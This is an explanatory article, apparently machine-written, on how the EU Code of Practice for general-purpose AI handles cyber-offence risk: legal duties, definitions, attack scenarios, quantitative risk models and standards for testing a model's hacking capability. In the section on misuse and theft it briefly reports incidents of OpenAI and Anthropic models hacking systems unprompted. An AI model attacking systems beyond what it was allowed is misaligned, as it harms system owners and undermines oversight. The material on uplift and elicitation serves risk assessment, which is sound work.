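# Cyber offence under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: assessing the risk and judging the evidence

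## The legal duty and what the Code means by cyber offence

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that offer large AI models in the European Union. It is meant to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which states many duties broadly. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and lists four risks that a company must assess for each one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. "Offence" here means attack rather than crime, and the term covers the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated cyber-attacks.

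A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can do many kinds of task. A company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider, and a provider that has signed the Code is a signatory. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers whether or not they have signed.

### Which models, and which duties

The heaviest duties fall only on providers of models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to judge while a model is still in training, so the legislators added a simpler test. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as worded in July 2026. CSET (2025), a technology-policy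 centre at Georgetown University, put GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old models, above this threshold. The threshold may change because the Commission is reviewing it, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic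 risk. A provider that thinks the regime should not apply to its model should say so at this stage, because later discussion is about particular risks and how large they are.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which on a natural reading excludes help that a much weaker model or a search engine gives equally well. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, so a risk can qualify before any attack has happened. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it and the people who use them.

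Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
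- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to assess whether a model helps attackers comes from the general duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risks. The article does not use the term "cyber offence", and it mentions cybersecurity only in relation to protecting the model itself.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

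### What signing the Code is worth

Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request. It will carry more weight than the Code because a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers.

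The Code can no longer be read as granting a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, if it ever could. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. A year earlier, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues had written in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Commentators have sometimes credited the Code with the presumption, including CSET, which called it a strong incentive to sign in July 2025.

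The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. Under the current *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes the result. In its assessment, it takes the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, where each member state has a representative. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that this Code is adequate. Article 55(2) still uses the word "approved", apparently as a leftover, but recital 41 treats an adequacy assessment as enough.

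So a signatory could follow the Code and still, in principle, breach Article 55. Signing does have a practical benefit, as the European Commission has told signatories that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and that it will trust them more because they are open about their measures. For cyber offence, the quality of the assessment still matters a good deal. The AI Office will look more favourably on a signatory whose documents are complete, but it can still find the reasoning in them poor.

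Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That count overstates the reach of the safety and security chapter, because only a few providers have models advanced enough for it to matter. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only that chapter and must now show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The company said it "supports AI safety" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

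Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, the company objected that the rules would hold back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories.

A provider that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. A provider that submits a gap analysis therefore still has to address much of the Code. If Meta's own procedure left out cyber offence, the analysis would show the omission and Meta would have to account for it. A non-signatory should also expect more requests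 for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office knows less about it at the outset.

### In what sense the assessment is mandatory

The Act mentions cyber offence in its preamble. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's page, lists risks that international approaches have singled out, including offensive cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own, so a provider working from the Act alone could at least try to argue that its model raises no such risk.

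A signatory to the Code must treat cyber offence as an identified systemic risk, even if its engineers are convinced that their model is very poor at hacking. Measure 2.1 sets out two ways of identifying systemic risks. Under the open-ended process in Measure 2.1(1), the provider compiles risks that its model might pose, studies their nature and sources, and decides which of them are systemic. Measure 2.1(2) adds the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, including cyber offence, and the provider cannot filter these out. The signatory must therefore write scenarios for cyber offence, analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

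Identifying a risk does not mean that it is high, or even that it is real for the model in question. Evidence that a model is weak at hacking counts at the analysis stage, where it bears on how large the risk is. This order seems right, because a provider that could drop cyber offence at the outset would be making the most consequential decision with the least evidence, before any serious testing. One objection is that providers will waste effort on models that plainly cannot do much harm. The Code partly addresses this with a principle of proportionality, under which the depth of scrutiny and the detail of the paperwork depend on the size of the risk. It also lightens some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", one that a provider can show to be no riskier than a model already accepted, though the provider must still complete the identification step first.

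The duty is less tightly worded for providers that have not signed the Code, but it is probably not much weaker. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and it does not distinguish between signatories and non-signatories.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

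Appendix 1.4(3) of the Code defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems such as critical infrastructure. The definition also covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact that offensive operations can have. The appendix gives four examples of how a model might bring this about.

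The words "large-scale sophisticated" are the main limit on the definition, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for either. Its instructions for cases of doubt are to read the entry in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the definition of systemic risk. That suggests measuring scale by consequences for the EU market or for society. An attack on thousands of companies would qualify, and so might an attack on a single electricity grid. Recital 110 supports this reading, since it mentions one event setting off a chain reaction that affects an entire city. "Sophisticated" has to describe the attack rather than the attacker, because the concern about lower barriers is that unsophisticated people will be able to mount sophisticated attacks.

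The two effects in the second sentence, lower barriers and greater impact, both concern uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Lower barriers increase the number of attackers, because people who lacked the skill can now get it from the model. Greater impact makes attackers more dangerous. For example, a capable group can run a campaign in days instead of months, or hit ten targets instead of one. The sentence joins the two effects with "or", so either is enough. A model that is too demanding for beginners can still raise the risk by speeding up professionals. So can a model that trains beginners but teaches professionals nothing.

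The four examples follow the course of an attack:

- *Automated vulnerability discovery* is finding flaws in software with little human effort.
- *Exploit generation* is writing the code that turns a flaw into a way in.
- *Operational use* is help during a live attack, for example in moving from one machine to the next inside a victim's network or in avoiding detection.
- *Attack scaling* is running the same operation against many targets at once.

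The four examples follow an "e.g.", so the list is open. A provider that found another way for its model to enable large attacks could not leave it out just because the Code does not list it.

Recital 110 already covered vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use. The final Code adds attack scaling as a route, critical infrastructure as a target (the recital mentions it, but under tool use), and a threshold of large and sophisticated attacks. It also shifts the emphasis from capabilities to the attacks they enable. Its entry on cyber offence therefore covers more routes than the recital but a narrower range of harm. The surrounding chapter also became more compact. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final version has ten.

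### Three cases

A single phishing email, a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password, falls outside the definition even if a model writes it. It is neither large in scale nor sophisticated, and people have long written such emails without help. But if a model researches thousands of employees at energy companies, writes to each of them individually, handles the replies and passes on the working passwords, that is attack scaling, and the phishing is the first step in a larger intrusion. Testing whether a model writes a good phishing email therefore doesn't show whether it poses a cyber offence risk.

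Automated discovery of flaws in industrial control software is much easier to classify. This software runs pumps, turbines and electrical substations, so the case matches both a route and a target that the drafters named. Defenders want the same capability so that they can find and fix the flaws, but the definition has no exemption for dual use. The drafters did list the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of risk that providers should consider, so providers can weigh defensive value when judging how large the risk is, but they must still do the assessment. A discovered flaw is also not yet an attack, since somebody still has to exploit it and reach equipment that may not be connected to the internet.

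The hardest of the three cases is the novice who directs a model through a full intrusion, from getting into a company's network to spreading through it and stealing or encrypting the data. This is a clear example of a lower barrier to entry. A provider would have only a weak argument that the case falls outside the definition because an attack on one small firm is not large-scale. The definition is about risk, which depends on how many people could now do the same thing and to whom. If one novice can do it, so can thousands, and some of them will attack a hospital. It is uncertain how to treat crude attacks that are large-scale in total but individually unsophisticated. A literal reading of the text excludes them, but the drafters asked for a purposive reading, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which favours counting them.

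### Misuse, theft and models that attack unprompted

People use "AI cyber risk" for several different problems, which the Code deals with in different places. Cyber offence is about misuse, where a person uses the model to attack somebody else. The words "enabling" and "malicious actors" in the definition both imply a human attacker.

Theft of the model is a matter of the provider's own security. It falls under the last duty in Article 55 and under Commitment 6 of the Code, where signatories undertake to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Theft can also lead to misuse, since a thief who holds the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) can use it without the provider's monitoring and can try to remove its refusals. That is presumably why Commitment 6 does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already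 download. But evidence that a model is well protected against theft does not show the AI Office what the model will do for a customer who wants to misuse it.

A model may also attack a computer system without being asked. This belongs mainly under loss of control, a separate entry in Appendix 1.4, which concerns humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Such incidents have already occurred. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, senior Commission officials responded to hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). By October, incidents at the laboratories had become an enforcement matter, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*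 (2026). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

How an incident is classified depends on who or what directed the attack, and each kind of risk requires different evidence. To assess misuse, a provider needs to know what the model can do in an attacker's hands and how well the safeguards hold. To assess unprompted attacks, it also needs to know what the model tends to do when nobody is directing it. Both kinds of attack rely on the same skills, so one set of hacking tests can inform both assessments. However, those tests cannot establish the model's tendencies, and a provider that classifies every attack as cyber offence will probably fail to examine them.

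### The assessment cycle

Once cyber offence is on the list, the provider assesses and manages it in repeated rounds. It identifies the risk and describes scenarios in which it could lead to harm. It then analyses the risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, tracing the pathways from capability to damage, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. Next it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for error, against criteria set out and justified in its Framework, its standing document on managing systemic risks. If the risk is acceptable, the provider may go ahead. If not, it adds safeguards or tighter security, or restricts or withholds the model, and starts again from identification. A signatory must complete at least one full round before placing the model on the market, and another when its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold or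 the use of the model changes materially. Between full rounds, it continues lighter tests and monitoring while the model is in development or in use.

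## Building attack scenarios and estimating the risk

Cyber offence covers very different attacks that call for different evidence, so the category is too broad for a provider to measure directly. Four Measures in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cover the steps from this category to a risk estimate: 2.2 on risk scenarios, 3.1 on "model-independent information" (evidence not tied to the provider's own model), 3.3 on risk modelling and 3.4 on the estimate itself.

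The estimate also draws on tests of the model itself, under Measure 3.2. The steps may overlap and repeat, and CSET notes that findings from risk modelling should shape the design of the tests. A provider will often write a scenario, find while modelling it that the estimate depends almost entirely on one step of the attack, and go back for better evidence on that step.

### What a scenario has to specify

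Measure 2.2 is a single sentence. It requires "appropriate" scenarios, including in their number and level of detail, and offers no template. A reasonable test is whether somebody could collect evidence for or against each part of the scenario, and for that it needs five parts. Here they are for an invented case:

- **Attacker:** a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals.
- **Target:** mid-sized European manufacturers whose remote-access software faces the internet.
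- **Steps the model helps with:** finding a flaw in that software, writing the exploit, and moving through the victim's network. The group still chooses victims, negotiates and launders the money itself.
- **Comparison without the model:** the same group buys exploits, or waits until somebody publishes one.
- **Harm:** ransom, lost production and recovery costs, in euros per successful attack.

A scenario such as "Criminals use the model to hack companies" has none of this detail, and no test result could count against it. The choice of attacker also affects later testing, because the provider's testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could.

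The steps in a scenario should make clear whether a person or the model is running the attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates scenarios where the model assists a human attacker from those where it carries out the whole attack, from reconnaissance to the final objective. The number of attacks still depends on skilled people's hours when the model assists, but depends more on the computing budget when it acts alone, so an autonomous model could carry out far more attacks at the same level of skill.

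There are too many combinations of attacker, target and method to model them all. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, narrowed the list with four rules. They favoured attacks common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to make a real difference, and removed near-duplicates. These rules are sensible for research, but a provider that copied them could miss the risks that matter most under the Code. Their example of an unrealistic scenario is a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, which would become realistic if a model lowered the barriers to entry far enough. A provider should therefore keep at least one scenario that has no precedent. The Code's instruction to extrapolate from development trends when identifying risks supports this.

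Few companies seem to work this way yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Ziosi vice-chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the drafters probably knew they were asking for more than common practice.

### Evidence that does not depend on the model

Measure 3.1 lists eight methods, including literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and expert panels. For cyber offence, the most useful subjects to research are past incidents, the attackers and their resources, and rival models.

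Data on cyber incidents is plentiful but of poor quality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses about USD 500 billion a year as the global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded USD 16.6 billion in losses for 2024, from 859,532 complaints. The first figure is about thirty times the second, partly because it is global and includes spending on defence, and partly because many victims never report their losses.

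A scenario requires figures for how often a particular kind of group attacks a particular kind of target and how often it succeeds, and neither total provides them. Murray and colleagues found that such figures are rare. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

Providers hold some of the best data on misuse. In one report, Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. But the catalogue had no entries for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users, such as letting AI direct an attack without human intervention. A provider that counts only catalogued techniques could therefore miss this behaviour.

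A common starting point for describing attackers is a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the people, time and money behind an operation. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) adds rough estimates of the number of actors at each level, drawn from a small survey.

| Level | People and time | Budget per operation | Example | Estimated number of actors |
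|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to USD 1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to USD 10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to USD 1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to USD 10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
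| OC5 | 1,000 people, years | Up to USD 1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

Barriers to entry matter because a model that gave OC2 hackers the abilities of an OC3 group could multiply the number of capable attackers by ten or more, even if only a fraction of the OC2 hackers used it. The Code describes a "non-state external threat" as ten professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million, which is very close to OC3. It uses this description for protecting models against theft, but a provider could reuse it in its misuse scenarios.

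A new model adds less risk if several models on the market can already do what it does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this idea, "marginal risk", as central to many analyses. The comparison depends on what current models can do. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in test networks without active defences, but cannot yet complete an entire attack on a well-defended target.

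Comparing a model with those already available is also easy to abuse. If five providers release equally capable models in the same month, each can point to the other four and report almost no added risk, although attackers are much better equipped than they were a month earlier. Published risk models also use different baselines. Murray and colleagues compare with a world where attackers get no significant benefit from AI, while Halstead and Righetti compare with one where AI stops improving. The four Measures do not settle which baseline to use, so the safest course is to report two comparisons, one with no useful AI and one with the models attackers already have.

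### Mapping the pathway to harm

AI companies often call this step "threat modelling". The Code's glossary lists the two terms as near-synonyms but uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. As Halstead and Righetti explain, a security team's threat model usually describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target, such as a bank's payment system. A risk model in the Code's sense traces the harm from the AI model to whoever suffers it. Halstead and Righetti also expect it to show how large or likely the harm is.

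Confusing threat models with risk models would be worst for cyber offence, because a provider needs a threat model for its own servers and a risk model for attacks on everyone else.

Most quantitative risk models share a simple core. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one attack pathway as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The provider calculates this once with the model and once without it, and the difference is the added harm. Adding up the differences over all pathways gives a total, provided that the pathways do not overlap.

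P is usually the hardest term to estimate, because an attack is a chain of steps. If every step must succeed, P is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked. With five steps at 60% each, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Raising one step to 77% increases that to about 10%. If an attacker has two independent ways through a step, with success probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Help with one of them adds less to that chance if the other already works well.

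The chain also shows which step is the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and concluded that by far the hardest step is obtaining an exploit that works on widely used software, gives a high level of control and requires no action from the victim. A model that can write such exploits removes the main obstacle to this pathway, which the ability to write excellent phishing emails does nothing to overcome.

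### A published model: SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI, a research organisation, has published one of the most detailed attempts to quantify these pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method and cites the Code among the frameworks that call for systematic modelling. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.

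Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these for a world without useful AI, using incident statistics and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. To connect the factors to measurable AI capabilities, they then used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts, in effect, how each factor would change if an AI system could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

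The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and answered again. This was slow, because one scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

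With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by hobbyists. It rose much further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios, and AI's estimated benefit was not consistently larger for either weak or strong attackers.

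The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method, since the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. This flaw makes the result hard to rely on.

The comparison between human and simulated experts is perhaps the most useful finding for a provider that hopes to automate this work. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the one scenario both groups estimated, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human estimates as using the model's, so eight of the nine results may be too low.

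Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model leaves out improvements in defence that would lower the estimates, and it assumes that attackers can completely bypass the AI's safeguards. It also handles rare catastrophes poorly. The model is becoming outdated too, since Halstead and Righetti report that AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026.

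Halstead and Righetti's worm study uses a simpler model, which multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They estimate that if AI enabled a quarter of OC2 hackers to write the rare exploits that worms need, given three months of full-time work, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly USD 1–10 billion a year. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least USD 10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the experts' baseline. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 15%, three times the superforecasters' baseline. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey. The median expert did not expect AI to reach this level until 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

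### What "at least state-of-the-art" can mean

Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as the best available methods. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". A provider therefore cannot defend its method just by showing that its competitors use the same one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is good evidence of what companies accept, including the view that they should weigh benefits to defenders. But following the report would not necessarily meet the Code's standard.

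But work at the forefront is still at an early stage. Ziosi and colleagues say that the use of established risk-analysis techniques for frontier AI is comparatively limited, and the SaferAI team warns against relying on its own figures. No published method has been shown to be accurate, so "state-of-the-art" can hardly mean accurate. It also cannot mean one particular technique, since the SaferAI and worm studies differ in their factors, baselines and use of experts.

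The steps the two share are a better guide. Both specify the attacker and the harm, separate the baseline from the AI's contribution, break the pathway into parts, consult outside experts in a structured way, and publish ranges along with their assumptions. A provider that does all this has a strong case that it meets the standard in 2026, and would find it hard to justify skipping most of it.

A signatory may have to explain its choice of method, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep justifications for the methods they rely on and to give them to the AI Office on request. A recital also allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. That might cover a model that fails even easy hacking tasks, but probably not one with borderline results.

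### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The example continues the scenario of criminal groups attacking European manufacturers and uses the same four factors as SaferAI.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 8% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Harm per success | EUR 2 million | EUR 2.5 million | 1.25 |
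| **Expected harm per year** | **EUR 160 million** | **EUR 600 million** | **3.75** |

Without the model, 40 groups make 1,000 attempts between them, 80 succeed, and the harm is EUR 160 million. With it, 60 groups make 2,400 attempts, 240 succeed, and the harm is EUR 600 million. The model adds EUR 440 million in harm a year.

The total almost quadruples although no single factor doubles, because the ratios multiply. A provider that looked at each factor separately might call every change modest. If we compare the logarithms of the ratios, as Murray and colleagues do, about two-thirds of the increase comes from more groups and more attempts. That suggests looking first at measures that limit the volume of attacks, such as detecting and closing accounts that run many of them.

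The number of groups is the hardest figure to defend, since it depends on how many criminals would take up this kind of attack because the model exists. Suppose the provider's experts put it anywhere from 45 to 90. Each extra group adds EUR 10 million, so the results are:

| Groups with the model | Expected harm per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | EUR 450 million | EUR 290 million |
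| 60 | EUR 600 million | EUR 440 million |
| 90 | EUR 900 million | EUR 740 million |

Varying one uncertain input, with everything else fixed, changes the estimate of added harm by a factor of about two and a half. Even this range understates the uncertainty a provider faces, because Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the number of OC3 actors runs from 100 to 1,000, a factor of ten.

### The same result in other formats

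Under Measure 3.4, risk estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of verbal ratings, and a matrix with percentages and sums in euros.

In a matrix, the invented result might appear as "probability: over 90%; damage: EUR 100 million to EUR 1 billion a year". The probability is high because 2,400 independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will almost always produce at least 200 successes. The format is easy to read and shows separately how likely and how severe the harm is. But the harm without the model, EUR 160 million, belongs in the same box, as do the results for 45 and 90 groups. The matrix therefore shows no effect from the model, although the model nearly quadruples the expected harm. Narrower bands would help, but the rating could then depend on which side of a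 line an uncertain figure fell.

Summarising the estimated risk in one word, such as "high", leaves out the comparison with a world without the model and does not separate probability from severity. Hundreds of moderate attacks and one possible catastrophe could both be rated "high", although they call for different safeguards. Such ratings are also hard to compare across companies unless each company defines its terms, because one provider's "high" could be another's "moderate".

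The figure of EUR 440 million is an annual average, and a single attack costing EUR 4.4 billion once every ten years would produce the same figure. It leaves out deaths and any loss of public trust, unless somebody has put a price on them. It also covers only one scenario, not the total cyber risk from the model. The most informative estimate would give the range, the baseline and the chance of an extreme year, with a one-word rating or a matrix as the summary.

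### Are the numbers only guesses?

The inputs to these risk estimates are largely matters of judgement. Anterola and colleagues say that they chose the values in their cyber calculation themselves, for illustration. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data links a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, and one of their nine experts put a factor that AI was supposed to increase at a third of its baseline. Multiplying the factors compounds any errors in them. If each of four factors is double its true value, the result is 16 times the true value. Readers may also trust a figure in euros more than they should, and a provider that wants a low result can get one by choosing 45 groups instead of 90.

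The usual reply is that a verbal rating is also guesswork, and is harder to inspect. An engineer who calls the risk "moderate" has assumed something about how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, perhaps without noticing. Once the provider writes down "60 groups", the AI Office, which has contracted for its own risk models, can ask where the number came from and try a different one.

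In the worm study, for example, the authors, experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed considerably about which attackers it would come from. A single rating would have hidden this disagreement, which matters because safeguards that stop individual hackers may do little against states.

Supporters of quantification also point to nuclear power. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its case, compares current practice in AI with reactor safety before 1975, when the American regulator published its first systematic study based on probabilities. Estimates about cyber-attacks may also improve with practice, but they will go out of date faster than those about reactors because criminals, unlike valves and pumps, adapt to defences. Murray and colleagues also note that ransom payments can swing wildly from one year to the next.

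On balance, the reply is a convincing argument for doing the calculation, but a much less convincing one for trusting the result. The estimates are useful for finding the assumption that matters most, comparing safeguards, and showing whether a risk is nearer to EUR 10 million or EUR 1 billion. They are unreliable when a risk is close to a limit. In the invented example, added harm would reach a limit of EUR 500 million at 66 groups, and nobody can count criminal groups that precisely.

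The Code still allows a provider to submit a purely qualitative estimate. This may be the more honest choice for an attack with no precedent, because the baseline is zero and any ratio to it is meaningless. Whatever the format, the provider must use a method that is at least state-of-the-art and justify the estimate in its Model Report.

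## Testing a model's offensive capability

The invented estimate for attacks on European manufacturers depended on how much more often an attack succeeds when the attackers have the model. No incident database can supply that number, and a provider gets closest to it by testing the model. Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "at least state-of-the-art" tests, and Appendix 3 sets the standard for them. The lighter tests that a signatory runs between full assessments need not meet that standard.

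### What the Code requires of a test

Measure 3.2 lets the provider choose how to test the model. Its examples include question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. It also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers explore what the model can do instead of only scoring it on a fixed list of tasks.

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the team ran it. Ways to show it include using large enough samples, repeating runs under varied conditions, reading the transcripts closely, and keeping the test tasks out of the training data. A simple fault can invalidate a result. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it was impossible to solve, which meant that even a capable model would have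 scored zero.

External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. A provider can support this by recording how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and settings. It conflicts with the need to keep test tasks secret, because published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. Under the Code, a provider can avoid this conflict by releasing its test material securely to the AI Office instead of publishing it.

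Under Appendix 3.4, the team must combine skill in testing models with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test method, or three years' work in a relevant field. For cyber offence, it would be sensible to include somebody who has broken into networks professionally. The team also needs adequate computing power, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make scores artificially low. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. That is realistic for running an existing test but not for building a new one.

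Adequate access includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as one that can't write it, so a test of the public version may underestimate the model's capability. Safeguards need separate tests, such as the jailbreak trials in which OpenAI found that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests.

### Matching the attacker

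Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through tools, prompts, computing time or further training. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and sets two minimum levels. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the provider's own scenario could. They must also match the expected conditions of use, including the tools that products built on the model will give it.

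In the scenario with ten professional criminals, several months and up to EUR 1 million, the group would write software that lets the model run commands and keep notes. They would start the model many times and step in when it got stuck. A provider that spends an afternoon testing the model without such software measures what a hobbyist might achieve, and learns little about what the criminal group could do.

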